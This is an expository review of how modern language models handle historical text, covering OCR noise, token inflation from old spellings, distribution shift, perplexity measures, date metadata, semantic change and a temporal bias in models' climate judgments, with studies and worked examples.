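# Modern language models on historical text: distribution shift, time-masking and metadata conditioning

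## What does it mean for old text to lie outside a model's training data?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It can fill gaps and continue passages, and with further training it can sort documents or answer questions. Developers train most of these models on recent web pages. Libraries have turned much of their centuries of print into searchable text by scanning the pages and running optical character recognition (OCR) software on the images. Modern models do worse on this text than on their training data because the language and the world have changed, scanning adds errors, and a passage separated from its page carries no date.

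Most people who apply models to old text are librarians, historians and digital-humanities researchers. They use the models to repair OCR output, index and search collections, and sort articles by date, topic or politics. *Reading the unreadable* (2025), for instance, re-read 84,000 pages of nineteenth-century periodicals with an image-to-text model and sorted the results into seventeen topics.

An advertisement from an 1868 issue of the *Tomahawk*, a British periodical, illustrates the difficulty. *CLOCR-C* (Bourne, 2024) prints the raw OCR beside a transcription. The advertisement announced a "Magnificent SUITE of PUBLIC and PRIVATE DINING-ROOMS, which have been re-decorated" at the Crystal Palace. The software produced "VATE DINING-ROOMS SUXTE which of PUBLIC have been and re-deco PRI rared", and ended the sentence with "is NOW OPEW".

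Some of this is misread letters (SUXTE, OPEW). Some of it comes from layout. The software ran neighbouring printed lines together, which split PRIVATE into two pieces in the wrong order and lost "Magnificent". Even a perfect transcription would leave problems. The Crystal Palace burned down in 1936, and on today's web the name probably refers more often to a football club. The same advertisement offers "dejeuners", a word that has almost disappeared from English. "NOW" means 1868, but a model given only the sentence can't check the date on the magazine's cover. Newspapers of the time are full of expressions like this. *Leveraging LLMs for Post-OCR Correction of Historical Newspapers* (Thomas, Gaizauskas and Lu, 2024) notes that they wrote "ult." for last month and "inst." for this one. A reader needs the date of the issue to know which month either abbreviation means.

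### Tokens, pretraining and further training

Before a model processes any text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are strings from a fixed list. Common words get one token each, and rarer words split into several. For example, the tokenizer of BERT, a model from 2018, turns *souvenir* into *so*, *uven* and *ir* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023, *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*). Old spelling splits words further. In *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?*, Levchenko (2026) found that five seventeenth-century Italian books needed 27.5% more tokens than modernised versions of the same sentences. Replacing just the long s (ſ) with an ordinary s removed about 79% of the excess.

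In pretraining, the model predicts a missing token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the true token gets a higher probability next time. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct tokens. Left-to-right models, such as the GPT family, predict each token from the tokens before it. Masked language models, such as BERT, predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The strongest models since BERT have been left-to-right, as Bourne recounts, but masked models are small and take little compute to train, and much of the research on historical text uses them.

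A pretrained model can be trained further in two ways, and papers often call both fine-tuning. Continued pretraining repeats the original prediction exercise on unlabelled text from the target period. Beelen and van Strien (2022), in *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better*, did this with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on half a billion tokens of nineteenth-century British newspapers, which took about a day per model. Training on labelled examples teaches a particular task and requires someone to supply the right answers. For one test, they used 10,200 newspaper excerpts, each labelled with the political leaning of the paper it came from. For OCR correction, each example pairs faulty text with the correct version, so a model given "A Con RAGEOUS POLICENIAN" learns to return "A COURAGEOUS POLICEMAN".

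### Two forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the text a model was trained on and the text somebody applies it to. To say anything more precise, it helps to split up the probability of meeting an input $x$ together with its correct output $y$:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ might be a newspaper paragraph and $y$ its political leaning, or $x$ a sentence with a gap and $y$ the missing word. The factor $p(x)$ describes which texts occur, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes what a text means or which label fits it.

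When only $p(x)$ changes, the inputs are unfamiliar, but what the model learned about the answers still holds. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on new kinds of data, rates this "covariate shift" as the easiest to tackle without further training. When $p(y \mid x)$ changes, the same input requires a different answer, so a model that did well on the old data can still get it wrong. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists job titles among the categories whose use changes in this way. In the nineteenth century, for example, *computer* was a job title, so a program that marks every mention of a person should mark the word in a text from 1880 but not in one from 2020.

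Papers name these changes inconsistently, so the formulas are safer to rely on. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) calls a change in $p(y \mid x)$ "concept drift". The 2022 review calls it "label shift", a term *Drift Happens* uses for a change in how common each label is. In practice the changes tend to occur together, and in plain word prediction they are nearly inseparable, because each word is first the answer to predict and then part of the context for the next prediction.

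Semantic change, a shift over time in what a word means or how people use it, is mainly a change in $p(y \mid x)$. It also affects $p(x)$, since a word with a new sense appears alongside different words. OCR noise mostly changes only $p(x)$. No writer ever produced SUXTE, for example, and the error doesn't change what the text describes. But a scanning error sometimes produces a real English word, which can change $p(y \mid x)$ too. In Thomas, Gaizauskas and Lu's data, the headline "A SAD CASE" appeared as "A BAD" followed by stray letters and punctuation, and the model they had trained to correct such errors restored it as "A BAD AFFRAY". The noise had changed $p(y \mid x)$ because "BAD" here stood for *sad* instead of its usual *bad*.

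Temporal misalignment is a gap between the period of a model's training text and the period of the text it is given. It is better to treat it as a cause of distribution shift than as another kind of shift, because it changes vocabulary, topics, meanings and facts all at once. OCR noise does not depend on this gap, since a bad scan of last year's newspaper is noisy and a careful transcription of a text from 1868 is not.

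Even a gap of a few years between training and test text can raise a model's loss. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate model on each year of three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and tested the models across years. Write $L(s,t)$ for the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, where loss is the average negative log-probability per token. The excess loss $L(s,t) - L(t,t)$ grew smoothly with the distance between the years, and it grew faster when the training year came before the test year. Applying a modern model to Victorian text means going backwards in time, the direction in which excess loss grew more slowly. That is mildly encouraging, but a result about a dozen years is weak evidence about a hundred and fifty. The years are also those of the crawl, so part of the drift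 reflects changes in which sites the crawler visited.

### Perplexity and pseudo-perplexity

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a left-to-right model predicts a text. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. A masked model has no left-to-right chain of probabilities to multiply, so *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) proposed pseudo-perplexity, which is calculated by hiding each token in turn, keeping all the others visible, and averaging in the same way.

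$$\mathrm{PPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, w_{t+1}, \dots, w_N)\right)$$

For a collection of many sentences, the sum runs over all of them and $N$ counts all their tokens. Take "God save the Queen" as four tokens, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the words before it | Probability given the words on both sides |
|---|---|---|
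| God | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| save | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Queen | 0.4 | 0.5 |

For the left-to-right model the negative logarithms are 4.61, 1.61, 0.69 and 0.92. Their average is 1.96, and $e^{1.96}$ gives a perplexity of about 7.1. For the masked model they are 0.22, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.28 and give a pseudo-perplexity of about 1.3. The masked model had more context to work from, so the two measures are not comparable, and the lower score does not make it five times better.

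Suppose the scanner reads *save* as *sare*, and the left-to-right model gives that token a probability of 0.0002. If nothing else changes, this one wrong letter raises perplexity from 7.1 to 39.8. If the scan is clean instead, and putting the year 1860 in front of the sentence (without scoring it) doubles the probability of *Queen* to 0.8, perplexity falls only to 5.9. In a hundred-token paragraph with one such word, the same doubling would lower it by less than 1%. Noise changes an average over tokens much more than the few date-dependent words do, even when those are the words a historian cares about.

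A lower perplexity score shows that a model predicts this sort of text better on average, but doesn't necessarily make it more useful. In Beelen and van Strien's experiments, continued pretraining cut DistilBERT's pseudo-perplexity on short newspaper fragments from 354 to 33. Yet when they trained both versions of the model to recognise a newspaper's politics, accuracy rose only from 80.0% to 82.8% with the continued pretraining. They wondered how far the model had adapted to the nineteenth century and how far to OCR errors.

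In Levchenko's study, seventeenth-century Italian had on average 2.4 times the perplexity of its modernised wording, but the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning) of the two versions stayed close, with a similarity above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. A search tool built on embeddings may therefore work on text that the model predicts badly. Low perplexity can also mislead, because a model may have memorised a much-reprinted classic but still handle other texts from the same period badly.

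Perplexity also mixes being right with being sure. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that picks between two options, always with the same confidence $c$, and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. The logarithm of its perplexity is

$$-a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

By this formula, a model that is right 80% of the time at 99% confidence has a perplexity of 2.53. A model that is right 70% of the time at 70% confidence has a perplexity of 1.84, so it ranks better despite being less accurate. Veličković and colleagues tracked a model through training on a small artificial task and found that distribution shift was a key cause of such misrankings. This is a problem for anyone using perplexity to rank models on old text.

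Pseudo-perplexity also makes rare words look far too predictable. When BERT predicts *so* in *souvenir*, the input still includes *uven* and *ir*, which make *so* easier to predict. Kauf and Ivanova demonstrated this problem and recommend hiding the later pieces of the word as well. Garbled words also split into pieces, so the original formula probably understates how much OCR noise hurts a masked model. Salazar and colleagues warn that scores cannot be compared across models with different token lists, although averaging over words instead of tokens reduces the problem.

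### What the catalogue holds

Libraries usually hold metadata as well as text. Metadata are facts about a document that cataloguers record separately from its words, such as the year, title, place of publication and, for some newspapers, political leaning. The collection that Beelen and van Strien used lists *The Sun* (unrelated to today's tabloid) as a liberal London paper, *The Liverpool Standard* as conservative and *The Statesman* as radical. The political labels come from Victorian reference works and later scholarship.

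This matters because of what a model does without the date. Write $m$ for the period of a text. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_m p(m \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, m)$$

A model that isn't given a passage's date in effect averages the answers for every period, weighting each period by how likely the passage is to come from it, based on the training text. If that text is mostly recent, the average leans towards the present. In a British newspaper, the gap in "due to ___ Majesty's" should be *his* in 1810 and *her* in 1860, so the year determines the answer. The 2022 review describes supplying similar context for product reviews, where "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Adding the product type to the input converts a change in $p(y \mid x)$ into a change in $p(x)$, or removes the shift altogether if the training data covered both types. Time-masking applies this idea to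 dates by putting the year in front of each training passage and sometimes hiding it.

Web crawls mostly lack such catalogue records. Librarians and archivists spend a long time compiling them, and nobody does that work for billions of web pages. Thomas, Block and Goldblum had to leave out the second version of Nemotron, a well-known training collection, because it has no date field. When a crawl does give a year, it is generally the year the crawler fetched the page. A transcription of the *Tomahawk* that went online in 2015 would be dated 2015 or later, and the model's only clue to the real date, 1868, would be the dining-rooms mentioned in the text.

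## How much worse do modern models do on old text?

The size of the loss depends on the measure, as Levchenko shows by applying several measures to the same sentences. The main material is 732 sentences from five Italian books printed between 1610 and 1689, with each sentence paired with a version in modern Italian. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the modern versions, and Levchenko checked that they kept the meaning. The University of Bologna's digital library holds these editions mainly as page images, so modern models have probably not trained on their exact text.

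One of the two comparison sets has 374 sentence pairs from Russian books published between 1752 and 1801. The other has about 400 sentences from the 1840–42 edition of Alessandro Manzoni's *I Promessi Sposi* (*The Betrothed*), probably the most famous Italian novel.

| | Italian, 1610–89 | Russian, 1752–1801 | Manzoni, 1840–42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens in the old version | 27.5% | 25.1% or 36.3% | about 0% |
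| Mean perplexity, old version | 115.5 | 38.2 | 41.5 |
| Mean perplexity, modern version | 51.8 | 36.7 | 26.6 |
| Old-to-modern ratio, averaged over sentences | 2.42 | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| Embedding similarity, old to modern | 0.85–0.94 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.92–0.99 |

One of the two token figures for Russian comes from Qwen's tokenizer and the other from OpenAI's. All the perplexities come from Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, a left-to-right model that is small by current standards. A larger model might give quite different ratios.

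### Why old spelling takes more tokens

The long s (ſ) usually has its own token, but it is so rare on the web that few longer tokens include it. When a book from 1610 prints *ſolamente* for *solamente* ("only"), the tokenizer splits the word around the ſ. Other old spellings, such as *u* for *v*, added less than 1% to the token count.

Old Russian books use letters that Russian has since dropped, such as yat (ѣ) and fita (ѳ), and OpenAI's list has no tokens for them. Computers store each of these letters as two bytes. A tokenizer with no token for a letter can use a token for each byte instead, so one letter becomes two tokens and the word around it splits too.

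Extra tokens cost money, because companies charge by the token. They also reduce how much text fits in a model's maximum input, by about 22% when the text needs 27.5% more tokens. But they are a poor guide to how hard a text is to predict. Manzoni's novel needs no extra tokens, yet its perplexity ratio is higher than the Russian one.

### What the perplexity ratios leave out

Averaging ratios biases the result upwards. If one sentence is twice as surprising in its old form as in its modern form, and another is half as surprising, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two effects cancel out. The mean ratio for Russian is also 1.25, but dividing the mean perplexities gives 38.2 / 36.7, or 1.04, so the old Russian text may be hardly any harder per token than its modern version.

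Perplexity is also an average per token, and the old versions have more tokens. *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares perplexities across models to detect false statements, points out that the later tokens of a split word are usually easier to predict than the first. Averaging per token therefore makes heavily split text look easier to predict than it is.

One remedy is to compare totals. If $T$ is the number of tokens, the total surprise of a text is $T \log \mathrm{PPL}$. For the Italian books,

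$$\frac{T_{\text{old}}\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{modern}}\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{modern}}} \approx 1.275 \times \frac{4.75}{3.95} \approx 1.53$$

so the old wording carries about 53% more surprise than the modern wording. The same calculation gives about 26% for the Russian (with Qwen's tokenizer) and 14% for Manzoni, which puts the Russian ahead of Manzoni instead of behind. These are rough figures. They treat the mean of many sentence perplexities as the perplexity of the whole text, and the Italian token counts come from OpenAI's tokenizer, not Qwen's.

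Levchenko worried that GPT-5-mini's modern Italian might be unusually easy to predict, which would exaggerate the ratios. As a check, Levchenko took the hardest book, an academic miscellany of 1687, and modernised only the long s (ſ), keeping the old vocabulary and grammar. Surprisingly, perplexity rose from 174.8 to 194.0, or from 3.27 to 3.63 times the modern baseline. Levchenko hypothesises that the old features together signal an old text, and that without the ſ, the text looks modern until an archaic word appears. If so, partial modernisation can make a text harder to predict.

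The perplexity probably rose mostly because replacing the long s removed some easy word-pieces. The replacement removes most of the extra tokens that the long s creates, which cuts this book's token count by roughly 17%. The logarithm of the perplexity, which is an average per token, rose by only 2%, from 5.16 to 5.27. The total over all tokens therefore fell by about 16%, so the text as a whole probably became easier to predict. A library that replaces the long s before running a model is probably not doing any harm.

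The check also can't show whether the remaining gap comes from the old vocabulary and grammar or from GPT-5-mini writing very predictable prose. Modern versions by human writers would help separate the two.

### Genre, date and fame

Among the five Italian books, date explains little of the difference in perplexity. A miscellany from 1687 has the highest ratio, 3.22, and a book of descriptive portraits from 1689 has the lowest, 1.81. The oldest, a religious treatise from 1610, falls between them at 2.44. The share of extra tokens barely varies, from 26% to 30%. Levchenko concludes that genre matters more than age.

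That is plausible, but each genre is represented by only one book, so the differences could also come from the author, the subject or the quality of the transcription. The portraits supplied only 36 sentences, while the treatise supplied 472 of the 732, so the headline ratio of 2.42 largely reflects the treatise.

Part of the genre effect seems to come from length and completeness. A 239-character sentence from the treatise had a perplexity of 17.1 despite its old spelling, while a 31-character fragment from the miscellany, ending in an abbreviation for *Monsignor*, had a perplexity of 2,697.5. Long devotional sentences are repetitive and give the model context for predicting later words, but a fragment gives it almost none.

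A text's fame is harder to correct for. Copies of *I Promessi Sposi* are all over the web, so it may be one of the classics that models have partly memorised. Its perplexity is 41.5, lower than that of even the modernised seventeenth-century sentences.

The comparison doesn't prove that memorisation is the reason, though. Manzoni's novel is also about 150 years younger than most of the other books, and its spelling is close to today's. An obscure Italian novel of the 1840s would make a better control. Researchers could also test memorisation directly by giving the model the start of a passage and counting how often it continues word for word.

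### Does naming the century help?

Levchenko also tried putting a short statement in front of each old sentence, such as the Italian for "The following is an Italian text of the seventeenth century". This reduced perplexity by an average of 58% for the Italian books and 17% for the Russian. The reduction was about 65% for four of the Italian books and 43% for the miscellany. Levchenko concludes that much of the difficulty arises because the input doesn't otherwise indicate the text's period.

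The effect is suspiciously large. A 58% cut would take the Italian mean from 115.5 to about 49, which is below the 51.8 of the modern versions without a prompt. The Russian text also ended up below its modern baseline. Stating the century seems unlikely on its own to make seventeenth-century theology easier to predict than a plain modern paraphrase of it, so the prefix is probably also helping in some other way.

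Levchenko reports no tests with a wrong century, with an irrelevant prefix, or with a prefix on the modern sentences too. Without these controls, several explanations remain open, especially for short sentences. The first words of an isolated sentence are hard to predict partly because the model has no evidence yet that the text is in Italian, and any Italian sentence placed in front would provide it.

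Another possibility is that the prefix replaces the first word of the old sentence as the default target of the model's attention. Left-to-right models direct a lot of their attention to whatever token comes first. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that if a model always had a special start marker in training, removing the marker greatly reduces performance. Levchenko's experiment can't show whether the prefix took over this role.

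It is also unclear whether the perplexities after prompting include the words of the prefix itself. If they do, the prefix could lower the score without helping at all. Take a 20-token sentence with a perplexity of 115.5, and a fluent 12-token prefix with a perplexity of 10 (the length and perplexity of the prefix are invented). Scoring all 32 tokens together gives

$$\exp\left(\frac{20 \times 4.75 + 12 \times 2.30}{32}\right) \approx 46$$

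This is a 60% drop, although no word in the old sentence has become easier to predict. With an 86-token sentence, the drop is only 26%. The paper gives the size of the Italian collection as about 15,000 tokens in one place and 62,870 in another, so either sentence length could be the average.

*What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives an extreme example of this effect from a masked language model. Adding a string of nonsense in front of a short Chinese sentence lowered the perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

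Such dilution probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. It should help short, very surprising fragments most, but the miscellany, where Levchenko found many of them, improved least. A better experiment would score only the old sentence after the right century, a wrong century, and an unrelated Italian sentence of the same length, then repeat this with the modern versions. The difference between the scores for the right and wrong centuries would show how much the date itself contributes.

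An, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a wrong-date test in *Time Travel Engine*, though they changed the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. They found patterns of activity in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that go with Old, Middle and Early Modern English, and with three early periods of Chinese. They then added one pattern at a time while the model processed old text. Perplexity was generally lowest when the pattern and the text were from the same period.

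This is decent evidence that information about the period can help, rather than just any disturbance. But An and colleagues built the patterns partly from the same collections that supplied the test texts, so the patterns may also reflect the habits of particular editors or genres. Their "Modern" period also runs from 1700 to the present, so the experiment can't show whether a model benefits from being told that a text dates from 1810 rather than 1860.

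### Loss on a real task

Few historians need a model to predict the next word of an old letter. Perplexity would still be useful if it tracked performance on the jobs they do need done, but the link is often weak. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, examined 85 versions of one model that differed in their tokenizers. How well a version predicted the text of a benchmark had a correlation of only −0.30 with its score on mathematics problems, and of about zero with its score on grammar. (A strong link would have given a figure near −1.)

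Their explanation is that a prediction score depends on every detail of an answer, including its format and spelling, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest. Wording can distort that ranking too. In the benchmark *Chronologic* (2026), modern models sometimes did worse than chance at picking authentic period answers by probability, because they gave higher probabilities to modern-sounding answers.

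Verkijk, Vossen and Sommerauer (2025), in *Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better*, measured the loss on a task that historians want done, marking the words that refer to events in the archives of the Dutch East India Company. The GLOBALISE project is doing this as part of making the archives searchable. They fill more than five million handwritten pages from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Some references to events are direct, such as "the ship left". Others are indirect, such as "the king's widow", which implies that the king is dead. Software had transcribed the handwriting, with errors, and the Dutch dates from before fixed spelling.

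Specialist historians labelled 107 pages from 15 documents, dated 1618 to 1777. Verkijk and colleagues trained six existing masked language models on 14 of the documents and tested them on the one left out. They repeated this for every document with five random starting points, producing 450 trained models. They also trained a seventh model, GloBERTise, from scratch on text from the archives alone, and treated its score as an upper bound.

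The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of marked words that really refer to events) and recall $R$ (the share of event words that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Model | Pretraining text | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloBERTise | The company's archives | 117 million | 0.56 |
| mBERT | Wikipedia in many languages | 179 million | 0.50 |
| GysBERT | Dutch, 1500–1950 | 110 million | 0.49 |
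| GysBERT-v2 | The same plus the archives | 110 million | 0.48 |
| XLM-R | Wikipedia and web text in many languages | 279 million | 0.46 |
| BERTje | Modern Dutch | 109 million | 0.45 |
| RobBERT | Modern Dutch | 117 million | 0.45 |

The modern Dutch models scored 0.45, about a fifth lower than the specialist's 0.56 but higher than a hand-built word list, which scored 0.34. When the list marked a word, it was right 83% of the time, but it found only 22% of the event words. GloBERTise, the best model, found 50%. The task is hard for people too, since the historians agreed with each other only 71% of the time on four of the documents.

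Small gaps in the table mean little, because scores typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between random starting points. Scores varied much more between documents. GloBERTise ranged from 0.40 on a document from 1713 to 0.72 on one from 1707, and BERTje and mBERT had the same worst and best documents. As with the Italian books, age doesn't explain the pattern, and Verkijk and colleagues suspect that subject matter does.

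"Bigger is not better" refers mainly to XLM-R, which had the most parameters and trained on 2.5 terabytes of text with 500 graphics processors. GloBERTise used 6 gigabytes and one graphics processor, and beat it by 0.10, probably because more web text adds very little about eighteenth-century shipping, unsettled spelling or handwriting-recognition errors. GloBERTise learned from all of these because the noise was deliberately left in its training data. Very noisy text was filtered out of GysBERT's training data, which may be why adding the archives didn't help.

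But XLM-R and mBERT differ in design and training method as well as size. Verkijk and colleagues also used the same training settings for every model, which may have suited some better than others. XLM-R's scores varied the most across starting points. All six ready-made models are of an older type and much smaller than today's leading systems, so the result is weak evidence about whether a far larger model would close the gap.

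The gap is also not purely an effect of time. GloBERTise's pretraining text resembled the test pages in genre and handwriting errors as well as in period, and it probably included unlabelled copies of those pages. The study shows how far general models fall short of a specialist, but because it has no matching test on modern Dutch, it doesn't show how much their performance drops on text from three centuries ago.

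### Can a model represent text that it predicts badly?

The high embedding similarities suggest that a model can capture the meaning of old text even when it predicts that text badly. The small Qwen model that predicted the old Italian so badly was also one of the three models Levchenko used to measure similarity, and its score for the Italian pairs was 0.94. Across the pairs, similarity measured with OpenAI's model correlated at only −0.29 with the perplexity ratio, so sentences that were much harder to predict were only slightly further from their modern versions. Levchenko concludes that libraries need not modernise old text before searching or classifying it.

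A high similarity score means little unless we know what score the same model gives unrelated texts. Verkijk and Vossen (2026), in *Out-of-Tune rather than Fine-Tuned*, found that random strings from the Dutch archives had a similarity of 0.99 in XLM-R and 0.44 in mBERT. Levchenko reports 0.22 to 0.35 for random pairs, so 0.85 looks high by comparison, but that single range covers all three models. The paired sentences also share many words, which could raise their scores. A more convincing test would check whether a modern query retrieves the right old sentence from thousands.

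Single words in noisy Dutch came out much worse. Verkijk and Vossen measured how far the similarity within a category, such as ships or trade goods, exceeds the similarity of random strings:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\text{mean similarity in category} - \text{mean similarity of random strings}}{\text{standard deviation for random strings}}$$

In the final layer, GloBERTise scored 1.25 for trade goods, mBERT 0.43 and RobBERT −0.84. The negative score means RobBERT represented trade goods as less alike than random strings. Its similarity score for *olie* and *olij*, two spellings of "oil", was 0.80, lower than the 0.82 for *olij* and *pistoolen* ("pistols").

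Yet RobBERT reached an F1 of 0.45 on event detection, well above the word list. Training on labelled examples can evidently make a model useful even when it represents the period poorly. But Verkijk and Vossen found that GloBERTise's score for trade goods fell from 1.25 to −0.57 after it was trained to recognise names. They suspect that models trained this way rely on task-specific shortcuts, which may fail on documents unlike the labelled ones.

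## How do changed meanings and changed facts mislead a model?

Some of the loss on old text comes from words whose meanings have changed. In 1830 a *coach* was nearly always a horse-drawn carriage. Today it is usually a sports trainer or, in Britain, a long-distance bus.

BERT represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers. It starts with the same vector for *coach* in every sentence, which it learned from mostly modern text. Each of the model's twelve layers then adjusts that vector using the vectors of the surrounding words. By the last layer, *coach* has quite different vectors near *horses* and near *players*, and a search tool or classifier built on BERT uses these final vectors.

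BERT doesn't calculate the following formula, but it is a useful idealisation of how context selects a sense:

$$\frac{P(\text{carriage}\mid\text{context})}{P(\text{trainer}\mid\text{context})}=\frac{P(\text{carriage})}{P(\text{trainer})}\times\frac{P(\text{context}\mid\text{carriage})}{P(\text{context}\mid\text{trainer})}$$

The first ratio on the right compares how common the two senses are in the training text, and the second compares how well each sense fits the surrounding words. Suppose the trainer sense is nine times as common as the other, so the first ratio is 1/9 (all the numbers here are invented).

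| Sentence from 1830 | Second ratio | Probability of "carriage" |
|---|---|---|
| The coach changed horses at Barnet | 500 | 98% |
| The coach was late again | 1 | 10% |
| The coach arrived with a fresh team | 1/20 | 0.6% |

In the first sentence, the neighbouring words point to the old sense. The second has no useful clues, so the model defaults to the modern sense. In the third, the context pushes the model further towards the modern sense, because *team* has changed too. In 1830 it meant the horses. Knowing the date would help with the second and third sentences. If the carriage sense is 1,000 times as common as the trainer sense in text from 1830, the probability of "carriage" in the third sentence rises to 98%, even with the same misleading second ratio.

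### Tests of word senses in old text

Researchers noticed in 2020 that BERT grouped *stage coach* with *go coach*, a phrase about bus travel, and left Cinderella's coach on its own. Qiu and Xu (2022), in *HistBERT*, suspected that BERT had trained on too little old text, so they continued its pretraining on twentieth-century American texts. One version, which used only documents containing *coach*, moved Cinderella's coach closer to the stagecoach and the stagecoach away from the express coach. Both changes were in the right direction, but the test had only 17 hand-picked uses of the word, some from the collection that supplied the training text.

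They also ran a broader test, using 3,285 pairs of passages in which people had rated how similar a word's two uses were. The correlation between these ratings and the similarity of the vectors, averaged over 16 words, rose from 0.25 for BERT to 0.29 for the version trained on ten decades of text. It rose for ten words and fell for six, including *coach*. The gain is small, and because the training text begins in the 1910s, the result is weak evidence about Victorian English.

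In *When Time Makes Sense*, Beelen, Nanni and colleagues (2021) used older text, taking dated quotations from the *Oxford English Dictionary* for twelve nouns and their synonyms. The task was to decide whether a word was used in a given sense. For *machine* as a mechanical device, a quotation about a "calculating machine" counts, but "The Church was excellent as a national refrigerating machine" does not. They averaged BERT's vectors for the training quotations of each sense, then gave each test quotation the sense whose average was closest to its own vector.

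They compared ordinary BERT with two versions that had continued pretraining on digitised British Library books. BERT 1850 used 1.3 billion words published before 1850, and BERT 1900 used 5.1 billion words, nearly all from before 1900. They also tried weighting the training quotations by date. For a test quotation from year $t$, a training quotation from year $t_i$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|t_i-t|+1}$$

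For a test quotation from 1800, one from 1805 therefore counts sixteen times as much as one from 1895. The scores are F1 for the chosen sense:

| Model | 1760–1850 | 1760–1850, weighted | 1760–1920 | 1760–1920, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 0.556 |
| BERT 1850 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.579 | 0.562 |
| BERT 1900 | 0.604 | 0.627 | 0.592 | 0.584 |

Continued pretraining improved every score, but by no more than 0.04. On the older quotations, weighting by date improved ordinary BERT more than half as much as training on 5.1 billion words did. Over the longer period, though, weighting made both adapted models worse. Beelen and colleagues found that weighting helped with abstract words such as *happiness* and *democracy* but could hurt results for *machine* and *power*, whose meanings changed more abruptly.

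The test probably understates the damage from semantic change. Beelen and colleagues deliberately left out classic cases such as *gay* and *mouse*. Dictionary editors also choose quotations that illustrate a sense, so these probably give more helpful context than an ordinary newspaper sentence. Even so, ordinary BERT found only 46% of the uses of the chosen sense in the older quotations.

Much larger models have since overtaken BERT. Ciletti (2026), in *Inspicio*, reviews evidence that the best of them come close to specialised systems at choosing word senses in modern languages, but still make mistakes with rare or subtle senses. Ciletti's system prompts a model to translate a Latin or Ancient Greek sentence and define one verb in it, then looks up matching senses in an English database. In a test of 150 verbs, the right sense was among the top 50 candidates 96% of the time. This is a lenient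 measure, and a Latin verb does not usually have a more common modern sense that a model could choose by mistake.

*HALTT* (2026), a historical lexicon of hateful terms, does not rely on a model alone to classify words. One reason is that models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive, even when they used to be neutral.

### Changed facts

A fact can change while every word keeps its meaning. In a British newspaper, "the late war" means the Napoleonic Wars in 1820 and the First World War in 1920. A model that represents *late* and *war* correctly can still pick the wrong war if nothing in the passage indicates the date.

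Even a stated date doesn't always help. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked Mistral-7B, a small model, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It answered Nawaz Sharif, which they counted as correct, but gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. They also tested six other models, including GPT-4, on questions drawn from the *New York Times* archive for 1987–2007. When they deleted the year from each question, the models still correctly answered 51% to 61% of the questions they had previously got right.

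Some of those questions have only one plausible answer with or without a year, so the result doesn't show that the models ignored dates half the time. The models are also all old by now. The Pakistan example does show that a frequently mentioned name can override the year in a question.

### A warming trend in the errors

Old weather reports offer a way to measure a changed assumption. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, gave six models 702 passages from 1500 to 2000, mostly in German, and asked how warm the month had been on a scale from −3 to +3. Climate historians had already assigned a value to each month, relative to a local historical baseline. The bias $b_i$ is the model's answer minus the historians' value. For each model, they fitted the line

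$$b_i=\alpha+\beta\,\text{year}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

If the slope $\beta$ is zero, the bias has no linear trend over time. A positive slope means that the answers become too warm, or less cold than they were, as the passages get more recent. All six slopes were positive:

| Model | Mean bias, 1500s | Mean bias, 1850–99 | Slope per century | Slope with dates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.33 | +0.60 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
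| GPT-5-mini | −0.53 | +0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Kimi-K2.6-Fast | −0.55 | +0.20 | 0.26 | not tested |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | −0.48 | +0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | −0.30 | +0.33 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.68 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

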